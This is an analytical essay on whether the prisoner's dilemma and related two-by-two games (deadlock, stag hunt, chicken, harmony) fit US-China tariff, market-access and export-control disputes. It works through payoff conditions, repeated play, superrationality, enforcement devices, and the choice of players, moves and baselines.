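# Does the prisoner's dilemma model US-China trade and technology relations, and what payoffs would it need?

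## The prisoner's dilemma and four games that resemble it

The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In it, two players each make the choice that is better for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had both chosen otherwise. Economists and political scientists have used it to explain arms races, overfishing and trade wars. Since 2018, when the United States and China began a long series of tariff increases on each other's goods, commentators have often applied it to those two governments. A commentary in Asia Times, for example, describes the tit-for-tat tariffs as at root a prisoner's dilemma, complicated by geopolitics, national pride and domestic politics. The hosts of the podcast episode *The U.S.-China trade war, according to game theory* consider four games that might fit, including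 the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

Most of the disputes concern tariffs, market access or export controls. A tariff is a customs duty on imported goods. A government sets it either as a percentage of the goods' value or as a fixed sum, such as the $7 per 100 kilograms in UNCTAD's *Tariffs*. Xiaobing Tang of the World Trade Organization defines market access as all the conditions a government imposes on a foreign product before it may enter the country. An export control is a rule that forbids selling a good or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so.

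### The prisoners and their four payoffs

Police arrest two people for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. The prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. This version comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), which traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 1950 they had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

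The prison terms can now go. Call staying silent "cooperate" and confessing "defect", and name each player's payoffs by letter:

- T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.
- R (reward) is the payoff when both cooperate.
- P (punishment) is the payoff when both defect.
- S (sucker) is the payoff for cooperating against a defector.

A player faces a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In the matrix below, 4 marks a player's best outcome and 1 the worst. The first number in each cell is the row player's and the second is the column player's.

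| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's dominant strategy, meaning it is better for Row whatever Column does. (Some writers also say that mutual cooperation "dominates" mutual defection, which compares outcomes instead of moves.) Defecting is also dominant for Column, so neither player needs to predict the other's move or know how the other ranks the outcomes.

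So both defect, and each gets 2. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing moves alone, because whoever switches to cooperating drops from 2 to 1. No other outcome is an equilibrium. If both cooperate, either player can go from 3 to 4 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 1 to 2 by defecting.

Yet both players prefer the cell with 3, 3. One outcome is better for both than another when each player ranks it higher, and a larger total is not enough. The Open University's online course *China and the USA* gives the example of a trade deal that brings the United States $50 million and costs China $10 million. The total rises by $40 million, but China will not sign unless someone coerces or compensates it. A deal that brings one country $30 million and the other $10 million has the same total and is better for both.

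A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. T > R gives a player a reason to exploit a cooperator, and P > S gives the same player a reason to defect in self-defence. Together they make defection dominant. R > P means that when both players defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A conflict that fails any of these three inequalities is not a strict prisoner's dilemma. If T only equals R and the other two hold, defecting still never hurts and sometimes helps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this case a weak prisoner's dilemma.

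### One swap away

A player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, and the prisoner's dilemma is one of these rankings. Swapping two adjacent payoffs in that ranking produces the games most similar to it.

Swap the middle pair, R and P, and the result is deadlock: T > P > R > S.

| Deadlock | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

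In Deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But here both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and as *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a paper that uses such games to test AI systems, points out, no other outcome would be better for both. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) gives the example of a believer in autarky, who would rather see every country protect its own producers than see every country open up.

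Swapping the top two payoffs, T and R, instead turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, with R > T > P > S. The name comes from a parable of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay in place, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither player has a dominant move now. Each does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A government with this ranking most prefers open trade on both sides, but would rather restrict trade than be the only one keeping it open. It doesn't want to cheat, but it needs a reason to believe the other side won't either. Two such governments can still end up imposing tariffs on each other if neither trusts the other.

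Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, P and S, gives the game of chicken, where T > R > S > P. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, mutual defection (the crash) is the worst outcome for both players. There are two equilibria in which one player defects and the other gives way. Chicken and the stag hunt each also have an equilibrium in which the players randomise between their moves. In a trade dispute with Chicken's payoffs, a government that is certain its rival will keep its tariffs does better to accept them than to retaliate, so each government tries to convince the other that it won't back down.

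Swapping a player's top two payoffs with each other, and the bottom two with each other, takes the player furthest from the dilemma. In *From Tragedy to Win-win*, a study of how changes in payoffs turn one game into another, Bruns (2018) shows that these swaps produce a game he calls Concord, with the ranking R > T > S > P.

| Harmony game | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
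| Row defects | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a harmony game, cooperation is dominant and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any ranking with R > T and S > P makes cooperation dominant and counts as a harmony game, though some papers use a stricter definition, such as R > S > T > P in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025). Oye's example is the pure economic liberal, who believes that openness is best for a country whatever other countries do. He finds this type "more common on economics faculties than in trade ministries". Two governments that held this belief would not need a trade agreement to open their markets to each other.

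These swaps can happen in practice because a government's payoffs depend on conditions that change. Oye cites Timothy McKeown's work on business cycles, according to which governments in a downturn see less benefit in mutual openness compared with mutual closure, and more in protecting their own market while others stay open. A deep enough slump could move a government from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, or from a prisoner's dilemma to deadlock, without any change in its rival.

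### Why the outcome does not identify the game

If two countries both keep restricting trade, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a stag hunt, because mutual defection is an equilibrium in all three. The remedy depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would gain from an enforceable agreement. In a stag hunt, each may need only reassurance that the other will cooperate. In deadlock, they have nothing to agree on unless someone adds other issues or payments to the bargain.

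Harrison Wagner (1983) raised this problem in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts that scholars had used them to explain. Oye offered a rule of thumb, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock", meaning that an analyst should ask whether any mutual interest exists before asking why two states failed to realise it. Similarly, he advised analysts who observe cooperation to consider harmony first. The rule is a good starting point, but settling a case still requires finding out how the players rank mutual openness and mutual restriction.

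### Two players, two rankings

All the matrices so far give both players the same ranking. Nothing requires that. Washington might rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma while Beijing ranks them as in deadlock, or the other way round:

| Mixed game | Column (deadlock) cooperates | Column (deadlock) defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row (prisoner's dilemma) cooperates | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Row (prisoner's dilemma) defects | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

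Defection is still the dominant strategy for both players, so both defect. Row would rather they had both cooperated, but Column prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two numbers in each cell add up to five, so the players rank the four outcomes in exactly opposite order. Bruns's chart of the two-by-two games labels this pairing Total Conflict. Row could sincerely call the situation a prisoner's dilemma and propose that both sides open up, and Column's refusal would be genuine because opening up would leave it worse off.

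When one player has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, that player always defects, so the other is choosing between P and S. A player with chicken payoffs prefers S and cooperates. Bruns calls this game Called Bluff, and its result is stable even though one side gets its best outcome and the other its second-worst. A harmony player also cooperates. A stag hunter prefers P, and defects if it knows the other player's ranking and expects the other to act on it. Both then end up at mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation and the stag hunter was never tempted to exploit the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma.

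### When the size of a payoff matters

If the game is played only once, only the ranking of each player's payoffs matters. Defection is still dominant if the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 100, 3, 2 and −50, because 100 is greater than 3 and 2 is greater than −50. American gains don't have to be measured against Chinese ones, because each player compares only their own payoffs. This makes the model easier to test, since estimates of each side's gains and losses can be rough as long as they get the order right.

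In repeated play, the sizes of the payoffs also matter, because a player may accept a loss today for the sake of later rounds. Researchers who study it usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which, as *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) explains, ensures that mutual cooperation beats an even mix of exploiting and being exploited. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the condition holds, since 6 is more than 5. With 100, 3, 2 and −50, it fails, since 6 is less than 50, and two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 25 a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

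### What a test of the model has to settle

Calling US-China trade a prisoner's dilemma is a claim about how Washington and Beijing each rank the possible outcomes. To check it, we first have to define which moves count as cooperation and which as defection. The Asia Times commentary counts lowering tariffs and opening trade as cooperation, and raising tariffs and restricting trade as defection. But a government can cut a tariff and tighten an export control in the same week, so an analyst must also decide whether to model tariffs and export controls as one game or two.

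The payoffs also depend on the baseline they are measured from. A tariff game in a Macmillan economics textbook compares each country's welfare with free trade. Both countries lose when both impose tariffs, yet mutual tariffs are the only equilibrium. Negotiators rarely start from free trade. If American officials think China was already restricting access to its market before the tariffs began, they see the United States as having received the sucker's payoff in a period that Chinese officials remember as mutual cooperation.

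How a government ranks the outcomes depends on what it values. It may care about national income, votes in a few regions, or its lead over the other country, and the Asia Times commentary counts neither side losing face among the rewards of mutual cooperation. Whatever the payoffs include, the same three questions apply to each government separately. If the other side stays open, does this government do better by restricting? If the other side restricts, does it do better by restricting too? Would it rather have both sides open than both closed?

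## What it means to say that cooperation dominates defection

In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can't dominate defection, because by definition defecting gives a higher payoff against both a cooperator (T > R) and a defector (P > S). If cooperation is the dominant strategy for the United States and China, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

People who say that cooperation dominates defection usually mean something more sensible. They may mean that both countries do better if both cooperate than if both defect, or that cooperating leads to better results over many rounds. They may mean that opening up benefits a country whatever its rival does, in which case the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Or they may mean that the two sides think so much alike that each should choose as if it were choosing for both.

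### Better for both

In every prisoner's dilemma, by definition, both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R > P). But this preference compares two outcomes, and no government can choose an outcome alone. Washington chooses its own tariffs, and the outcome also depends on what Beijing chooses.

Chinese official language mostly makes this comparison. *China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations* (2019), a State Council Information Office white paper from the first trade war, contains the best-known wording: "Cooperation is the only correct choice for China and the US". The government released another white paper in April 2025. *China-US trade ties mutually beneficial* (2025), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, summarizes the message as cooperation benefiting both sides and confrontation harming both. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated it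 after the Beijing summit of May 2026, saying "We both gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi* (2026).

China's cooperation depends on what the United States does, so "the only correct choice" is not a claim that cooperation dominates defection. If it were, China would keep its market open even while the United States restricted trade. The 2019 white paper instead describes how China answered the American tariffs of 2018 with higher tariffs on $110 billion of American goods, retaliated again in May 2019, and promised to fight a trade war "if necessary". At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Wang set out one scenario of cooperation and one of decoupling. He called win-win cooperation part of "the only right choice" and said that whether it happens depends on the attitude of the United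 States, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi* (2026). President Xi Jinping told President Trump in September 2026 that cooperation is a two-way street, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

These statements and actions suggest that China's ranking includes R > P > S, but they leave T's position open. If China would gain by restricting trade while America stayed open, T is above R and China has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If it wouldn't, China may be in a stag hunt, and reassurance could be enough to secure cooperation. Official statements are unlikely to settle this, since a government that wanted to exploit an open partner would have good reason to hide it.

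The American counterpart would be a claim that the United States should restrict trade whatever China does. That would be a claim of dominance (T > R and P > S), and it would fit both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma. China Daily reported Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying in Munich that American and Chinese interests "will often not align", but also that it would be "geopolitical malpractice" for major powers to stop talking to China. He didn't go as far as claiming dominance, since interests that often conflict are compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, chicken and several other games.

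Commentators sometimes combine a claim about dominance with a claim about outcomes. In The Hill's *China and the ‘prisoner’s dilemma’* (2021), the financial consultant Richard Shinder argues that the game gives "a higher expected value from transgressive behavior", then urges both countries to look for the "optimal" outcome in which both win. Both statements can be true of the same prisoner's dilemma. Shinder also thinks that each side behaves badly because it can't know what the other will do, and that a clearer view of the other's motives would help. This explanation is less convincing, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma who knew the other's move for certain would still defect. Better information about motives helps in a stag hunt, which may be closer to the situation he has in mind.

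### Better whatever the rival does

Economists who argue for unilateral free trade are claiming that cooperation is dominant. A tariff makes imports more expensive for a country's own households and manufacturers. Another country's tariffs do further harm, but they don't reduce that harm. So a government should remove its own tariffs whether its rival removes them (R > T) or keeps them (S > P). These are the payoffs of a harmony game.

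In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma because giving away a cap is always a cost. Trade negotiators often treat opening a market as a similar concession, to be exchanged for access elsewhere. Economists who favour unilateral free trade reply that the imports are the benefit, so opening a market, unlike giving away a cap, is not a cost to the country that does it.

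The Chinese government makes half of this argument in its 2019 white paper, which states that the American tariffs bring the United States no benefit and then lists costs to the American economy. It includes estimates that a 25 percent tariff on furniture would cost American consumers an extra $4.6 billion a year, and that trade friction could lower American GDP by $64–91 billion a year, or about 0.3–0.5 percent. Neither figure shows that the United States would lose from a tariff that China didn't answer. The furniture figure leaves out the tariff revenue. The GDP figure covers the friction as a whole, including China's retaliation, so it bears more on R and P than on T. Whether a one-sided tariff benefits the country that imposes it depends largely on how much of it foreign sellers absorb.

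If the argument holds for the United States, it should hold for China too. China promises in the white paper that its door "will only open even wider". But a government that believed its own tariffs only hurt itself would need another reason to retaliate. The white paper gives one, "national dignity", which would have to be part of the payoff. Another possible reason is that retaliating now may get the Americans to lower their tariffs later, in which case the game has more than one round.

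### Better over many rounds

In a 2021 Project Syndicate article, the political scientist Minxin Pei advised Washington and Beijing to follow the work of Robert Axelrod, who ran computer simulations of repeated games. According to Pei, the best long-term strategy is to cooperate first and then play tit-for-tat, copying the other side's last move. Pei thought Xi was better placed to move first, for example by readmitting the American journalists China had expelled.

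This advice compares rules for a whole series of rounds, so it doesn't contradict the fact that defecting is dominant in each round. Suppose that two players play ten rounds with the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each follows one of two rules, tit-for-tat or always defecting. Their totals are:

| Ten rounds | Column plays tit-for-tat | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 19, 22 |
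| Row always defects | 22, 19 | 20, 20 |

Neither tit-for-tat nor always defecting dominates the other. Tit-for-tat is the better reply to tit-for-tat, earning 30 rather than 22, and always defecting is the better reply to always defecting, earning 20 rather than 19. The choice between the two rules is therefore a stag hunt, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma.

The table also shows why Pei thinks a first gesture risks little. Trying tit-for-tat loses one point if the other side always defects and gains eight if it reciprocates, so it is worth trying if the chance of reciprocation is above one in nine. Real gestures may risk a larger loss.

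If both players know that the tenth round is the last, each does better to defect in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The mathematician John Nash saw the importance of this in his comments on Flood and Dresher's original experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from open-ended ones. He also noted that in an open-ended game, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever can be an equilibrium. This requires both players to care enough about later rounds. An equilibrium strategy is also only a best reply to the other player's strategy, which is a weaker property than dominance.

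Axelrod did not think any of this applied to a game played once. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited him to play a single round, Axelrod defected, in Hofstadter's words, "without any compunctions".

### Choosing as if for both

Hofstadter wanted to show that rational players should cooperate even in a single round. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he recounts writing to twenty friends in 1983 and asking each for one move, C or D, to be played against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors $1 each, and a lone defector $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

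Hofstadter argued by analogy with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither causes the other's answer. If reason also has a single answer to the question of whether to cooperate, everyone who reasons correctly will make the same move. Each player will then get $57 if all cooperate or $19 if all defect, so the rational move is to cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

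Hofstadter's argument doesn't make cooperation dominant, because he removes the two cells of the matrix in which the players choose differently. A dominance argument compares the moves in all four cells.

Philosophers have a version that doesn't need identical reasoning. Evidential decision theory advises a person to judge each act by what they should expect to happen given that they do it. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same move as you. Then you should cooperate if

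pR + (1 − p)S > pP + (1 − p)T.

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, your expected payoff is 1 + 2p if you cooperate and 4 − 2p if you defect, so you should cooperate if p is above 75 percent. With Hofstadter's dollar payoffs, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71 percent. So the sizes of the payoffs matter here even in a game played once.

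The threshold can be much lower. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979), each prisoner decides whether to take a thousand dollars, knowing that the other gets a million only if he leaves it. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the threshold is (1 + r)/2, or 50.05 percent. When the other player's cooperation matters far more to you than the gain from defecting, a slight resemblance between the two of you is enough to meet the threshold.

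Lewis didn't accept the conclusion. He gave the standard reply from causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. A prisoner's choice has no effect on his partner's, and "he would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted", so he is a thousand dollars better off defecting even if he is certain that they will decide alike. Hofstadter answers by imagining the other players' moves in a pile of sealed envelopes. He agrees that your choice can't change what is inside them, but argues that if you reach a move by logic, you should conclude that the others have already reached the same one. Philosophers still disagree about this.

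Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected, as Lewis would have, and six cooperated, so each defector collected $43 and each cooperator $15. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he correctly predicted six or seven cooperators, then defected because that paid about three times as much. His similarity to the others helped him predict their choices but gave him no reason to cooperate.

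Hofstadter extended his idea to the United States and the Soviet Union, whose belief systems he considered nearly interchangeable. Someone could say the same of the United States and China today. One objection is that the two governments are far from being copies of each other. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, gives the best answer to this. It argues that the players don't need to be alike in general, only to make decisions about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way, and that two rational players do.

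I don't think this is enough for Washington and Beijing.

Pei notes that Biden faced strong bipartisan opposition to undoing Trump's tariffs, while Xi had more room to manoeuvre, so the two governments don't reach decisions by the same process. They may also rank the outcomes differently, whereas Hofstadter's argument requires a symmetric game. Lewis says in a footnote that if the partner is too unlike you, defecting is rational on any view.

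Governments usually announce tariffs publicly, and once Washington has seen Beijing's move, its own choice gives it no new evidence about that move. American and Chinese tariffs have often risen together, but the 2019 white paper describes the Chinese increases as responses to American ones. That is a causal link, which even a strict follower of causal decision theory would take into account. It supports the argument about many rounds but not superrationality.

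### Changing the payoffs

Governments can also make cooperation dominant by changing the game. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty F on any player who defects, whatever the other does. T becomes T − F and P becomes P − F, while R and S stay the same. Cooperation is now dominant if R > T − F and S > P − F, so F must be larger than both T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector.

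With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both differences are 1, so any penalty above 1 is enough. With F = 1.5, the game becomes:

| Penalty of 1.5 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| Row defects | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both players now cooperate, and neither ever pays the penalty. In the example with the caps, F has to be more than the value each person puts on their own cap, whatever the size of the gains from trade. If the payoffs are 100, 3, 2 and −50, F has to be above 97, because a player gains 97 by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating.

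A penalty for defection that exceeds only one of the differences T − R and P − S produces a different game. In Hofstadter's game, T − R is $2 and P − S is $1, so a fine of $1.50 leaves T = $3.50, R = $3, P = −$0.50 and S = $0, which is chicken. If the loss from being the only cooperator (P − S) is larger than the gain from being the only defector (T − R), as with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the same penalty produces a stag hunt. A treaty that punishes only a lone defector, and lets the other side retaliate freely, can produce a stag hunt at best, because P stays above S.

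Side payments can have the same effect. If each player makes a binding promise to pay the other an amount b for cooperating, the payments cancel out when both cooperate. A lone defector gets T − b and a lone cooperator gets S + b, so b must exceed the same two differences as F. But players may not choose to make these promises. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, a paper on side payments, shows that binding offers made before a game don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even with complete information and costless contracts.

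A third option is to tie the two moves together. Suppose each government can sign a binding deal to open its market only if the other signs too. A government that signs gets R if the other signs and P if it doesn't, while a government that refuses gets P either way. If R > P, signing is better than refusing when the other government signs and no worse when it doesn't. This is probably the most defensible version of the Chinese claim that cooperation is the only correct choice, and the "reciprocal tariff reduction" that Wang announced after the Beijing summit has this form.

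All of these devices need someone to decide whether a government has defected and to penalize it if it has. The biologist Garrett Hardin, whose work Hofstadter discusses, wanted societies to control the use of shared resources with penalties such as parking tickets and jail sentences, which a state can enforce on its citizens. No court can enforce such penalties on Washington or Beijing. When their talks broke down in May 2019, each accused the other of backtracking on what they had agreed.

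## Choosing the players, the moves and the starting point

An accusation of backtracking depends on a view of what each side owed the other at the start. Anyone who draws a payoff matrix of the dispute also adopts such a view, often without stating it, and chooses who the players are and which policies count as moves. These choices can determine whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma before any payoffs are assigned.

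The dispute over access to China's market is the clearest example. Since 2018, the United States has objected less to Chinese tariffs than to subsidies, government purchasing that favours domestic suppliers, licences that officials can delay or refuse, and joint-venture rules that let a foreign company operate only with a Chinese partner. In the simplest version of the game, China either opens its market further or keeps these policies, and the United States either keeps its tariffs low or raises them.

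### Who is playing

Most published matrices treat each country as a single player with one ranking of the outcomes. But companies do the trading, and they don't always share their government's interests. According to *The Facts and China's Position on China-US Trade Friction* (2018), from China's State Council Information Office, companies with foreign investors produced 59 percent of China's trade surplus with the United States in 2017. An American tariff on Chinese goods therefore falls partly on foreign companies, some of them American.

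Treating companies as players also helps with the argument over technology. American officials say that China forces foreign companies to hand over technology, and Chinese officials say that the companies sign contracts voluntarily. Suppose that two American companies want to sell in China, and officials there will license only companies that share their designs. If one refuses and the other accepts, the one that refuses loses the market. If both accept, both face a new Chinese competitor. They might do better if both refused and China then had to admit them without conditions. The two companies may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, even though each signs willingly. A matrix that includes only the American and Chinese governments leaves out this game.

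Industries differ too. EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026) reports that American industry groups support new tariffs on China and other economies. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026), Gundermann argues that the same tariffs will hurt American efforts to reduce the world's excess factory capacity. Treating the United States as one player means deciding how much each of these interests counts.

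In the Asia Times commentary, Kok How Lee argues that the game is not a repeated one for China, which may only need to outlast Trump. His American player is an administration, while Löchel and Tang (2024), in *Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century*, treat the players as two states in an endless game. The players' lifespan can matter as much as any payoff, because Nash's point about games with a known last round applies here.

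A modeller can leave third countries out if nothing they do changes how either player ranks the four outcomes. That is a strong assumption for tariffs. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) cites American data showing that China's share of the American deficit in goods fell from 47.5 percent in 2018 to 24.6 percent in 2024. The total deficit still reached $1.2 trillion in 2024, because deficits with other countries grew. This outcome met the aim of a smaller deficit with China but not the aim of a smaller total deficit, and a two-player matrix can't represent the difference.

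Third countries can also change a player's losses. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to join American controls on chip-making equipment, which Löchel and Tang count as a way for the United States to increase China's loss. Some moves can't be aimed at one country. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, a member normally has to offer every other member the same tariff. When China cut its general tariff on cars to 15 percent in 2018, the lower rate also applied to German and Japanese carmakers.

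*TradeWar* (2026), a test of how well AI systems negotiate trade deals, uses a fuller game in which many countries act on partial information and can change tariffs, trade shares or support for their own industries. This is closer to real trade policy, but each player no longer has a single T, R, P and S, so we can't check for a prisoner's dilemma just by comparing those four payoffs.

### Which moves count

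Governments can set a tariff at any rate, but many payoff matrices include only two options, imposing a tariff or not. The rate a modeller picks to stand for "defect" can change which game the matrix represents.

Take two identical countries with invented payoffs. If a country sets a tariff of t, measured in tens of percentage points, its own welfare changes by 2t − t², and the other country loses 2t. Cooperating means no tariff. The payoffs are then:

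| Payoff | Defecting means 10 percent | Defecting means 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | −3 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| P | −1 | −9 |
| S | −2 | −6 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game |

In this example, 10 percent is the optimal tariff, the rate that maximises a country's own welfare given the other country's tariff. Any tariff below 20 percent gives a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20 percent, a tariff hurts the country that imposes it even if the other doesn't respond, so not imposing it is the dominant strategy. Even if very high tariffs hurt both countries, either may still be tempted by a modest one.

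A yes-or-no choice about tariffs also fits the current truce badly. In November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026), China suspended a 24 percent additional tariff on American goods for two more months and kept another of 10 percent. Both governments seem to treat this as cooperation. Even a new tariff can be compatible with the truce. Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is "Structural Excess Capacity"?* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that a planned 7.5 percent American tariff would bring Trump's second-term duties on China back to about 20 percent, a level that Beijing had called consistent with the truce.

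Tariffs are also only one of the possible moves. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China also suspended port fees, export controls on 16 American entities, and measures against 11 companies on its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign firms. Washington suspended measures against China's maritime industry and a rule extending export controls to affiliates of companies it had already listed.

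If each government could only switch each kind of measure on or off, China's four kinds (including tariffs) would give it 16 possible moves, and the United States' three would give it eight. The matrix would have 128 cells instead of four, and in most of them some restrictions would be in force and others suspended. Both governments defect all the time if a modeller counts any restriction as defection, but they cooperate for long stretches if only new tariffs count.

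Market access adds the problem that some moves are hard to see. Tariffs are published, and ownership limits are also visible. The 2025 white paper describes how China removed these limits for foreign banks in 2018 and allowed full foreign ownership of securities firms and insurers from 2020. But outsiders can't easily observe a cheap loan from a state bank or pressure on a company during a licensing meeting, so the other government has to infer these moves from their effects.

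The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) makes an inference of this kind in its cases on excess capacity. Its notice opening them compared global factory use, at 75.0 to 75.9 percent of capacity, with a healthy rate of about 80 percent for many sectors. According to Econbrowser, the 80 percent figure comes from research on steel. A recession also lowers factory use, and a global average can't show which government caused the surplus. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including China, had unreasonable policies that burden American commerce. For China, it listed nine categories of conduct, including industrial planning and help for state-owned companies on non-commercial terms, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). This conduct is better evidence of a government's moves than the capacity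 figures are. China's commerce ministry had already called the overcapacity charge a pretext for tariffs, according to China Daily's *China opposes possible US tariffs over so-called 'overcapacity'* (2026).

Subsidies also affect the other country differently from restrictions. A joint-venture rule makes it harder for American companies to sell in China, while a subsidy to a Chinese factory gives American manufacturers more competition and American buyers cheaper goods. Whether the United States receives the sucker's payoff therefore depends partly on whether the American player represents manufacturers, buyers or both.

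### Who defected first

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. In March 2018, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) published the results of a Section 301 investigation into Chinese practices on technology and intellectual property. It concluded that China used joint-venture requirements, investment restrictions and licensing reviews to pressure American companies into transferring technology, and that it set discriminatory terms for licensing foreign technology. It also accused China of directing the purchase of American companies for their technology and supporting theft from American companies' computer networks. USTR estimated the harm at $50 billion or more a year, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

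On this account, China had been defecting for years while the United States cooperated, and the American tariffs of 2018 were a response.

The Chinese government replied in its 2018 white paper that it had never had policies to force technology transfer, and that foreign companies had moved older technology to China because it was profitable. It said China had also met its WTO commitments on goods by 2010, cutting its overall tariff level from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent. It rejected the American idea of reciprocity, in which both countries would have the same tariffs and the same access in every sector. China joined the WTO as a developing country, and the rules allow such members more protection at first in return for opening later. On this account, both sides had been cooperating until the United States defected.

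The two accounts are strongest on different points. Tariff levels are easy to check, and they support China's claim to have opened its market. Its claim about technology is harder to assess. The 2025 white paper cites laws that forbid officials to force technology transfer, but they date from 2019, so they are weak evidence of what happened before the American investigation. On developing-country treatment, both sides can cite the 2018 white paper, which calls China the world's largest trader in goods and puts its income per person at 14.5 percent of the American level.

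The disagreement is about which situation to call mutual cooperation:

| Situation | Starting from an open Chinese market | Starting from the policies of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| China opens further, US tariffs stay low | Mutual cooperation | China gives more than cooperation requires |
| China keeps its restrictions, US tariffs stay low | China defects, US cooperates | Mutual cooperation |
| China keeps its restrictions, US raises tariffs | Mutual defection | US defects, China cooperates |
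| China also retaliates with tariffs, US raises tariffs | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |

A starting point can also mean the zero from which a modeller measures gains and losses. Moving that zero doesn't affect the game, because it shifts all four of a player's payoffs by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. But changing which situation counts as mutual cooperation can change the game.

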